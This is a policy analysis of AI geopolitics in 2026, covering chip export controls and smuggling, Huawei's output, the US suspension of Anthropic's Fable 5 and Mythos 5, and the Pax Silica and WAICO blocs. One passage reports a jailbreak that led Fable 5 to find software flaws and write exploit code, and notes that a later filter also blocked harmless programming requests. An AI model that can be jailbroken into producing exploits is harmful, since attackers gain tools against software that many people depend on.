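Suppose a Malaysian data centre has 10,000 H100s and rents 700 of them to Chinese companies. Those 700 chips total about 11 million TPP, which is below the threshold, so the rule does not apply. If the centre is linked to another that rents them 100 more, the total passes the threshold, because the rule counts centres that share work as one. Below the threshold, a Chinese company could still rent enough chips to run a large model for its customers, but training a frontier model takes tens of thousands.

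Data centres that already exceeded the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also contains claims about the legality of earlier rentals, and Morrison Foerster considers these claims open to challenge. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of diversion. Stan (2026) explains in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that companies headquartered in the United States can avoid this requirement if the exporter files monthly reports. An American company can therefore build data centres in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence rules.

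The same rule repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, eighteen months after officials stopped enforcing it. It kept the claim that US law covers advanced chips made anywhere with American technology, but dropped the licence category for model weights. As a result, the United States now has no special export category for AI models, although it has detailed rules for the chips that run them.

The rule may not last either. It came out days before Trump was due to meet China's president, Xi Jinping, and Rhodium Group thinks fear of Chinese retaliation could keep the United States from fully enforcing its controls. A law would be harder to trade away. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the government direct authority over rented compute. Another bill, the MATCH Act, would press allies to adopt American limits on chipmaking equipment.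 *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the research company SemiAnalysis, still listed both bills as coming legislation on 4 December. Congress has also questioned NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at a hearing.

### Smuggled chips

Estimates of chip smuggling vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Nanos and colleagues more recently gave a higher estimate, that restricted NVIDIA chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. That is about five times the capacity of Huawei's data-centre campus at Horinger, one of the largest AI sites in the country.

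Court cases show some of the methods. In December 2025 US prosecutors announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The prosecutors said workers in American warehouses replaced NVIDIA's labels with those of a company that did not exist. In 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro over a much larger alleged scheme, in which a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Prosecuted cases are probably a small and unrepresentative part of the trade.

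The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, suggests that enforcement was also weak. US officials suspected the company of passing NVIDIA chips to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after NVIDIA's top lawyer contacted the export-control agency, and that it delayed blacklisting Megaspeed for months. The department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, after leaks about Huang's personal ties to a former Megaspeed executive caused a scandal. Huang resigned but was back in his job by early December. Japan had been similarly slow to act against Toshiba Machine.

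The controls may have had an effect despite smuggling, because smugglers charge for their risk and cannot provide normal support. Downing reports that a rack of NVIDIA's B300 chips was selling for $2.8 million on the Chinese black market in November. The price had been rising sharply, which suggests that chips were getting harder to find.

The growing use of Chinese models outside China is harder to restrict. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services abroad also help those models spread. The November rule covers compute supplied to Chinese companies. If a Malaysian company downloads Kimi K3 and runs it for its own customers, the rule would probably not apply, because no Chinese company is renting compute.

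### Huawei's chips and its largest sites

In 2019 and 2020 the first Trump administration cut Huawei off from American technology and from TSMC's factories in Taiwan. Huawei turned to a Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, but also kept getting foreign parts. CSIS reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of the main components for Huawei's AI chips, on orders placed through shell companies. The November 2026 rule tightens the checks that chip factories must make on such customers.

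In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with about 6 million for NVIDIA. Huawei's best chip also has about a seventh of the performance of NVIDIA's B300, so Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much compute as NVIDIA.

Somala and Bye attribute much of the gap between Huawei and NVIDIA to export controls on chipmaking equipment. SMIC can't buy the lithography machines that print the smallest features, so it fits fewer transistors on each chip. Huawei is compensating with larger chips. It plans to connect 8,192 of them in one system, while NVIDIA connects 72 much faster ones, but it's hard to move data quickly between distant chips in a system that large. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind NVIDIA until 2030 because NVIDIA keeps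 improving too.

Epoch AI has also compared individual sites. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia. Researchers counted and measured the cooling units visible in satellite images, and worked out from the heat these units can remove that four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to AI servers. They then estimated which chips Huawei had available to fill each building when it opened.

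Three of Horinger's buildings were running in November. They held about 113,000 Huawei chips, with the combined performance of 81,000 H100s. That is about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The 90 per cent range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3 to 12 per cent of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

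The comparison is less informative about the two countries as a whole. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger than Horinger, and China's compute could be spread over more sites. Horinger also runs on Huawei chips, so it does not show how much Chinese companies can do with smuggled and rented American chips.

### Slowing a rival and spurring it

Controls on chips have encouraged China to build a substitute, while controls on chipmaking equipment have limited the quality and supply of that substitute. When Chinese developers cannot buy from NVIDIA, they buy from Huawei instead, and those sales pay for better chips. But without the best lithography machines, Huawei can't make as many chips as its customers want. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes a New York Times headline calling Huawei "central to China's A.I. push". The headline is right about the direction of Chinese industry, though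 Huawei's output is still small.

China would have wanted its own chip industry even without American restrictions. Its Made in China 2025 plan set targets for domestic semiconductors in 2015, before the United States restricted Huawei. American policy probably sped up an existing programme, but nobody knows by how much.

Huang argues that controls speed up this programme and that selling to China would slow it down. Huawei's chip shortage weakens this argument for now. Huawei already sells every chip it can make, so it would lose few sales to NVIDIA, and American chips would mostly add to China's compute. Huang's argument would be stronger in a few years if Huawei had chips to spare and needed buyers.

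Rhodium Group has modelled the effect of American policy in two scenarios. In the looser one, Chinese companies can rent compute through large American cloud providers. In the stricter one, the United States enforces controls on rentals and smuggling and ends the H200 licences. The figures below are Rhodium's estimates for each scenario of how many times more compute the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese companies could use.

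| | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter controls | 17 times | 5 times |

If Chinese production would grow at the same rate under either policy, stricter controls always increase the American lead. But if strict controls cause Chinese production to grow quickly instead of slowly, the lead is fivefold under both policies, and the United States loses its Chinese sales without increasing its lead. Which scenario is more accurate depends mainly on equipment. Chinese companies cannot expand output quickly while SMIC lacks the best machines, even if they want to, so stricter controls will probably slow China more than they spur it until about 2030.

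US limits have affected Chinese models much less than the gap in chips would suggest. Huawei's chips are about four years behind NVIDIA's, but China's best models are only months behind America's. Smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers) explain part of the difference. The United States began to close all these routes in the autumn of 2026, and Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind as a result. If the new controls hold through 2027 and the gap between models stays the same, compute will have mattered less than both American administrations assumed.

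## Who may use the strongest US models

Chip controls work slowly because buyers keep the chips they already have. In June 2026, the US government used the same body of law to cut off foreign access to two AI models within hours. Until that spring, American developers had decided who could use their models. The government intervened after Anthropic built a model that it considered too dangerous to sell to everyone.

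### Project Glasswing

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company feared the model would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely. Mythos was very good at finding unnoticed software flaws, which attackers can exploit until someone repairs them. Anthropic therefore offered the model first to organisations that maintain widely used software, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

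Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, all American, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. Within two months the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and checking and repairing flaws took longer than finding them.

On 2 June Anthropic announced that about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers, would join Project Glasswing. For most of them, a successful attack could affect more than 100 million people, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, but meeting them did not entitle an organisation to join. Glasswing was therefore a club, although a company ran it and chose members mainly by how much damage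 an attack on them would do.

Anthropic expected many other developers to have similar models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. The main benefit of membership was therefore extra time to repair systems before attackers had similar tools. A French water company that got the model in June had two months less to do this than an American bank.

### The order of 12 June

On the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directed officials to set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, would decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for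 up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" got it, and would choose those partners together with the government. The order described the scheme as voluntary and ruled out using it to create a compulsory licence.

A week later Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that made Fable 5 identify several software flaws. In one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

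On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Customers who used Fable 5 through large cloud platforms also lost access. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

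Woodward and Rogoyski identify the document as an "is-informed" letter, which lets the department require a licence from a single company without publishing a general rule. The United States had never before enforced export controls against the use of a running model, and foreigners' remote use of American software had not generally counted as an export. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order an escalation and told developers to consider whether they needed to check their users' nationality.

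### Talks at the G7 and the end of the ban

Leaders of the G7, seven large, wealthy democracies, met in Evian, France, three days after the order. At the opening dinner, representatives of several countries raised the idea of wider access with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, according to diplomats quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. Under the plan, the United States would let selected "trusted partners" use the most advanced American models. One diplomat said these could be countries or companies. The EU was already seeking access to Mythos to study its effects.

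The summit produced no agreement. European leaders also met Trump and the heads of AI companies there, but RUSI says they did not discuss the order and reached no firm conclusion. Access seems to have come up only in side conversations with Lutnick, even though the order affected every other government at the summit.

The government restored access in stages, starting with Americans. On 26 June it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The same day, OpenAI said it was limiting its own new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to a small group of trusted partners. *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the administration had requested this limit.

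The Commerce Department lifted the ban on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to search its models for security problems and repair them, tell the government about malicious use, and help write standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The company also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and staff and compute for testing. A new filter blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

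Foreign defenders had to wait longer. When Fable 5 came back, only American organisations could use Mythos 5, the version meant for defenders, and Anthropic was still talking to the government about access for Glasswing's international partners. A student in Lyon could therefore use Fable 5 again before a foreign power company in Glasswing could use Mythos 5.

### A list without published criteria

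In July, CNBC reported that partners in Glasswing and in Daybreak, a similar OpenAI programme, now needed government approval. According to Quartz (2026), a new programme called Gold Eagle would make these decisions centrally. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). The companies could hardly ignore a request so soon after the government had shown that it could take a model off the market overnight.

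On 4 August officials presented companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta with the framework that the June order required. The companies at the meeting accepted it, but the White House decided not to publish the framework, its thresholds or the list of trusted partners, according to Fortune (2026). Smaller developers objected to being kept uninformed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that during the 30-day review a developer would have to limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. It was still unclear whether a foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner.

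The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported that companies were by then competing for a place on the list, but nobody outside the administration understood how it chose companies.

The government has a reason to keep the technical threshold secret, since publishing it could show attackers which abilities worry it most. But that does not explain why applicants cannot find out what security they need. Pakistan has failed to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but it can at least read the factors that members are supposed to consider and argue that it meets them. A Brazilian bank that wants early access to an American model has no comparable list of factors to read.

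### Britain loses its early access and gets it back

Britain had better access than most countries because its AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models for developers before release. AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American officials had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and concerned models the two companies launched on 22 September. A senior US official justified the request by saying that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. British and American testers had both examined Fable 5 before its release in June, so the policy cannot have been very old.

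AISI had also lost access to Mythos 5.1, a newer version of Anthropic's restricted model, so it no longer had the head start that early testing gives.

The White House reversed its decision by 11 October, after Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied privately, according to a Telegraph report summarised in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the change as a sign of a softer American attitude to international work on AI safety. The administration gave no public explanation, so it is hard to know whether Narayan's arguments persuaded it or American officials simply found AISI's tests useful.

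Britain did not become more deferential in return. The day after the report, Narayan was due to say in a speech that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. He also planned to require operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches.

### The case for restriction and the case against it

The argument for Glasswing was that defenders needed a head start. The independent software developer Willison (2026) accepted it on the day of the announcement in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, noting that Mythos had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Restricting the model also made Anthropic look important, and some observers dismissed the announcement as publicity. But partners found thousands of flaws in the following weeks, which suggests that the danger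 was real.

The government argued for the June order on the grounds that hostile users could jailbreak Fable 5 and reach the abilities that Anthropic had tried to lock away. The Next Web mentions a reported fear, supported only by anonymous sources, that a group linked to China would do so. The government's concern had some basis in Anthropic's own *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which said that no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that someone would probably find a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. If safeguards will eventually fail, limiting the number of users reduces the chance that one of them is an attacker when that happens.

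Anthropic replied that this jailbreak had revealed nothing new. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could write the same exploit code. Banning foreigners from Fable 5 therefore did not deprive attackers of what the Amazon researchers had found. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in this conclusion, and its tests covered only the reported technique, so they could not rule out that someone had found a worse one. Still, the government has not published any evidence of a more serious jailbreak.

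The order also divided users by nationality, which had little to do with the danger. On paper, an American criminal could keep using Fable 5 while a Dutch hospital could not. Glasswing's members, by contrast, were organisations whose software many people depend on. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that nationality rules are also hard to enforce on individual accounts, because attackers can misuse ordinary commercial ones. A spy could, for example, borrow an American's account.

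Anthropic and RUSI both accept some government control over releases and object mainly to how the United States exercised it. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. RUSI asks who sets the levels of access, by what published criteria, and how someone denied access can appeal. It contrasts the American system with the EU's AI Act, which also lets officials demand access to models but sets out their powers publicly. RUSI also warns that without a common standard, each company has to negotiate with the government alone and is easier to pressure.

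An ally can use a model through servers without receiving a copy that someone could steal. Theft from the companies may be a more serious risk. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, said in October that the companies' security could not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. If he is right, keeping British testers out did little to protect the models from the most capable attackers.

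There is a strong case for giving defenders a few months' head start, but a much weaker one for excluding foreign defenders. American companies depend on foreign suppliers and software, and a flaw in a shared program endangers its users in every country.

### Plans for independent models

President Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Several governments were already planning alternatives. The European Commission had just announced measures to promote European AI tools and data centres, and a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK said they would design Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Plans like these take months to prepare, so the June order probably strengthened the case for them more than it caused them.

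Much of what governments have announced does not exist yet. The table shows the position in mid-2026, using figures from Woodward and Rogoyski and the British plan from RUSI.

| | Announced or planned | Already spent or built |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | A 5-gigawatt data-centre campus | About $148 billion reportedly invested in AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and the Falcon open-weight models |
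| Saudi Arabia | More than $100 billion of investment and 2,200 megawatts of data centres | Arabic-language models |
| EU | €200 billion of investment, with four or five sites of about 100,000 chips each | No completed site |
| Britain | A sovereign frontier model | An agreement to design it |
| India | A supercomputer paid for by the United Arab Emirates | Sarvam's models for Indian languages, in use in health and education |

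Even if the EU builds all its planned sites, they will have 400,000 to 500,000 chips in total, fewer than the about 550,000 at SpaceX's Colossus 2. The European sites would also use imported chips, and European industry pays roughly twice as much for electricity as American industry.

Foreign involvement is common elsewhere too. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a Center for a New American Security index of national AI projects, in which about 70 per cent of projects have at least one foreign partner and four-fifths of those partners are American. A government that moves its work from an American cloud to a national data centre full of American chips still depends on American suppliers, though in a different way.

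Catching up with the frontier also gets more expensive over time, even though matching any given model gets cheaper. The cost of training a frontier model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, while better methods have halved the compute needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. Suppose a frontier model costs $100 million to train today. If both trends continue, a country could match it in sixteen months for about $25 million, but a new frontier model would by then cost about $530 million.

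Researchers at Oxford have proposed that middle-sized powers develop advanced AI jointly, though the proposal has no budget. Pooling money would help with the costs, and no single member could cut off the others as easily as the United States can now. The members would still need foreign chips, and they would have to agree on who holds the model's weights and who may use them.

### Open-weight models and bargaining

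Running someone else's model is much cheaper than training one. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country could run open-weight models for its government and essential services for tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting a model to a national language costs less than $10 million. Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones, but no foreign government can switch off a copy that a country already holds.

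Countries were turning to open-weight models before the June order. In February, for example, Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, a Latin American model. RUSI expects American restrictions to strengthen this trend and help China gain influence, but neither RUSI nor Woodward and Rogoyski measure how many users switched because of the ban.

Future open-weight models are a less certain fallback. China could stop its companies from publishing them, for instance after someone used one to attack Chinese targets. The United States was also reported in July to be considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models. An association writing on behalf of 179 founders and companies asked Washington to base safeguards on a model's abilities and use instead of on whether its weights were public. Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta and others argued in a joint statement that defenders need models as capable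 as those attackers use. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own lawful copies of weights and the hardware to run them.

The AI policy researcher Anton Leicht argues that countries without frontier developers should bargain over access. They have leverage partly because American companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad and do not want to lose it. But Anthropic also wanted to keep its foreign customers in June, and the US government overruled it. The bargain therefore has to offer something to the US government as well as to the companies.

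Britain's experience suggests that this can work. It had testing expertise that was useful to the Americans, and it regained its early access within weeks. But the White House restored that access as informally as it had removed it, and could remove it again. A written agreement with a notice period would give a country more protection, since its hospitals and power companies would at least have time to switch to another model.

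Other governments also want a say in the rules. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help set controls rather than have them imposed. Axios also reports that the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, while the White House was restricting their access to frontier models. Joining left them with less to offer if they hoped to trade cooperation on supply chains for access to models.

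## Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Two groups of governments focused on AI took shape in 2026, one led by the United States and the other by China. Pax Silica consists of countries that the United States regards as trusted partners in the AI supply chain, which runs from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai, is meant to help developing countries get and use AI, and China says any country may join. By these descriptions, Pax Silica is a supplier club and WAICO offers nondiscriminatory access. So far, neither gives its members much AI that other countries cannot get.

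### Declarations and a treaty

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with a declaration on securing supply chains. The Washington technology think tank ITIF (2026) lists seven original signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. India, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, the Philippines and three Nordic countries followed. Ten more signed in June 2026, including Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the EU. That brought the total to 24, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*.

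Also in June, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI policy. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. At least ten of the 35 had not signed the original declaration.

The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November is about protecting sensitive technology. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, lists ten signatories: the original seven plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign a week later, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) still referred to ten countries on 3 December.

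According to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026), the declaration covers everything from hardware and software to energy, logistics and data. One of its central aims is to stop technical knowledge from leaking. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the declaration sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

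China proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement a year later. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Eight more, including Vietnam, Iran, Georgia and Tanzania, signed at the end of July. By November there were 38 founding members, according to China's foreign ministry, quoted in Cao and Sun's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026).

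| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Political declarations | A treaty that governments ratify |
| Members | 25 by August 2026, counting the EU as one | 38 founding members |
| Who can join | Partners that the United States trusts | Any willing government, according to China |
| Decisions | No announced voting rules | Members described as equals; official summaries do not give the voting rules |
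| Money | A proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to check cargo in Panama | Chinese aid pledges; official summaries do not mention dues |
| Work | Five working groups on protecting technology and infrastructure | Training and access, matching suppliers with users, and support for the UN's work on AI |
| Duties | Cooperation against leaks | Very few |

WAICO therefore has the firmer legal form. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, making China the first country to ratify it. Kazakov (2026) reported in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* that Russia's government accepted it later that month.

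But the treaty seems to place few obligations on the countries that ratify it. Yicai's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), citing Chinese state television, says that members may cooperate with whomever they like and will face no "unnecessary" restrictions on developing AI. Thompson and Verdier would expect this of an organisation that wants every country to join. Pax Silica has not asked much of its members either, which is more surprising because it can choose them.

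That could change if the working groups agree on common controls. Each government would then have to write them into its own law and apply them to its own companies. Wassenaar works the same way, and its members can still make different decisions about the same machine.

### What Pax Silica members receive

Pax Silica has not given its members a right to chips. Singapore, an original member, signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. Four days later, the United States included Singapore in the new licence requirement for chip exports to high-risk destinations, along with Indonesia and Brazil, both founders of WAICO.

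Countries have also obtained chips without joining. Saudi Arabia was not among the 24 signatories of June 2026, yet its company Humain had the same chip allowance as G42 in the Emirates. Both allowances predate Pax Silica. For a Gulf state, a deal with the White House has so far mattered far more than signing the declaration.

Pax Silica members have had no better access to models than outsiders. The European Commission signed Pax Silica for the EU on 25 June, during the Fable 5 ban, which applied to members and outsiders alike. Britain was a founding member, but its testers lost early access to new American models in September.

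The proposed $250 million fund would not change much. If an advanced chip costs $40,000, the fund would buy 6,250 chips, less than a fifth of the number the United States authorised for G42 alone. Bureaucracy Times also questions how the United States will pay for its commitments and monitor them.

The European Commission had other reasons to join. Its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) mentions more resilient supply chains, better coordination with allies and new opportunities for European business. Members may also get a say in future export controls. If the working groups decide which chipmaking parts need protection, a Dutch official taking part can object before the list is final. These are reasonable motives, but they have little to do with access to frontier AI.

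Membership can also bring projects that local people do not want. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines have protested against a planned Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. The protests show that a government that signs the pact may still be unable to provide the land, power and public consent that a supply chain needs.

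### What WAICO members receive

At the Shanghai conference where WAICO was launched, Xi Jinping promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years. He also promised to set up centres for applying AI with regional blocs such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and to provide a Chinese AI system for weather warnings in 30 countries. Caixin Global's summary describes these pledges as offers to developing countries and regional blocs, not as benefits reserved for WAICO members.

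The training is small in scale. Even if all the places went to the 37 founding members other than China, each could train only about 27 people a year. That could help a small ministry in Togo substantially, but it would not produce a national AI industry.

None of these pledges includes chips, and China has few to spare, since Huawei cannot meet demand at home. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, called in his speech at the conference for developing countries to have broader access to advanced models and computing power, which suggests that the new organisation does not already provide it. Anyone can download Chinese open-weight models, including Americans, so access to them does not depend on membership.

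WAICO's work on technical standards may matter more in the long run. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists harmonising standards and making systems work together among WAICO's main functions. If Uzbekistan and Ethiopia base their public procurement rules on standards that Chinese products already meet, Chinese suppliers will have an advantage there for years. The benefit to China would exceed the cost of a few thousand training places.

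### How closed the club is

Pax Silica has admitted many countries that the United States used to treat with more suspicion. India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were in the Diffusion Rule's middle group. Those five make up half of the San Francisco signatories. The wider membership also includes Kazakhstan, which has close ties to both Russia and China.

However, Pax Silica is still a club, because it has not announced conditions that would entitle any country that met them to join. Its membership suggests that Washington looks for countries with something to contribute. Chile and Kazakhstan have minerals, Qatar has energy and money, Panama has its canal, and India has engineers and a huge market. A poor country with none of these would have trouble making a case for admission, however well it guarded its data centres.

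The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* says the initiative sets a "political and material perimeter", and lists Taiwan and Canada among the guests. Taiwan's guest status is the strangest, because its factories make the best AI chips. It is probably not a member because most governments do not recognise it as a state.

The European Commission signed for the whole EU, and Germany, Greece, Finland, Sweden and the Netherlands also signed individually. France and Poland were not on the list of individual signatories in June. Unlike the Diffusion Rule's division of the EU, this one does Poland little harm, because membership does not bring chips. It could become important if the United States later ties licences to individual signatures.

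### How equal the open organisation is

When China proposed the organisation in 2025, the diplomat Ma Zhaoxu said it would be open to any willing government, as Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reported. Its growth from 29 founding members to 38 members within months suggests joining is easy. No G7 country has joined, but there is no sign that China has turned one away.

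WAICO is open to all the governments that China recognises. Taiwan could not join whatever conditions it met, because China regards it as a province and works to keep it out of intergovernmental bodies.

A more important limit is that equal membership does not guarantee equal supply. Intelsat charged its customers equal prices even though its members had unequal votes. WAICO is open to join and describes its members as sovereign equals, but the principles China has published do not require nondiscriminatory access, such as offering Brazil and Togo the same terms for chips or compute. Even with a vote equal to China's, Togo could not make Huawei sell it anything. China also proposed the organisation, hosts it and is its only member close to the AI frontier.

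Equal votes did little to attract countries to Intersputnik when they could use Intelsat instead. WAICO can attract countries more easily because its members do not have to choose, and because the United States offers no cheaper or more open equivalent.

Chinese scholars have recognised the risk of dependence. In *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a study from Fudan University in Shanghai, Yao (2026) argues that cooperation should go beyond selling equipment, opening platforms and running short courses, and should help developing countries have their own data centres, language models and specialists. By that standard, Xi's pledges are only a start. Yao also praises Malaysia for building a "sovereign" AI system. One of the system's operators uses Chinese chips and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. This gives Malaysia an alternative to American suppliers, but relying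 on Huawei for new chips is also a form of dependence.

### Joining one, both or neither

Kazakhstan joined both groups within a month. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said in Shanghai that AI offered a chance to move beyond zero-sum competition, and that governance should cover the whole supply chain, including semiconductors. He offered to host WAICO's Central Asian office and proposed a "digital bridge" with China. Kazakhstan borders China and sells minerals that American companies want, so it has good reason to stay friendly with both sides.

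Chinese officials say that WAICO allows this, and Pax Silica evidently does too, at least for now. Kazakhstan has not signed the San Francisco Declaration, and signing it would be harder to reconcile with a close technical partnership with China. If the working groups asked members to keep certain knowledge from Chinese companies, Tokayev's digital bridge would be an obvious problem.

The BRICS group of large emerging economies has divided. In a 2025 joint statement, its leaders rejected a fragmented system of AI governance and said that the UN should be at the centre. Two members, India and the United Arab Emirates, soon signed Pax Silica, while Brazil, Russia, Indonesia, Ethiopia and Iran joined China in WAICO. India probably gave more weight to its border dispute with China and its desire for foreign investment in its chip industry than to the joint statement.

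Brazil's President Lula da Silva has often criticised the power of large technology companies, and his government plans to spend about $4 billion on AI over four years. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) notes that a Brazilian minister, Esther Dweck, attended the signing in Shanghai. Her presence suggests that Brazil took the organisation seriously. The decision was easier for Russia and Iran because they had no American offer to lose.

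Taiwan belongs to neither group because of its disputed status. Canada was a guest of Pax Silica at the beginning but was not among the signatories in June, although it had been in the top group under the Diffusion Rule. Evidently, close allies of the United States are not always members of its AI club.

### The case for trusted partners and the case against exclusive groups

When India signed the declaration in February 2026, Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, said the signatories were rejecting "weaponised dependency", according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026). China refines most of the world's rare-earth metals, which many electronic products need, and restricted exports of several of them in 2025. A country that relies on one supplier can lose access in any political dispute, so it makes sense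 to build mines and factories in several friendly countries.

In November Helberg added that a chip's design, the machine that makes it and the port that ships it may all be in different countries. One careless country can therefore undo the others' precautions, a point the Toshiba and Kongsberg case supports.

Helberg's argument about dependency is weaker as a reason to rely on the United States. Four months after the Delhi signing, the US government cut off its allies' access to Fable 5 without warning. A government that took his advice seriously would want several suppliers of AI models as well as of metals.

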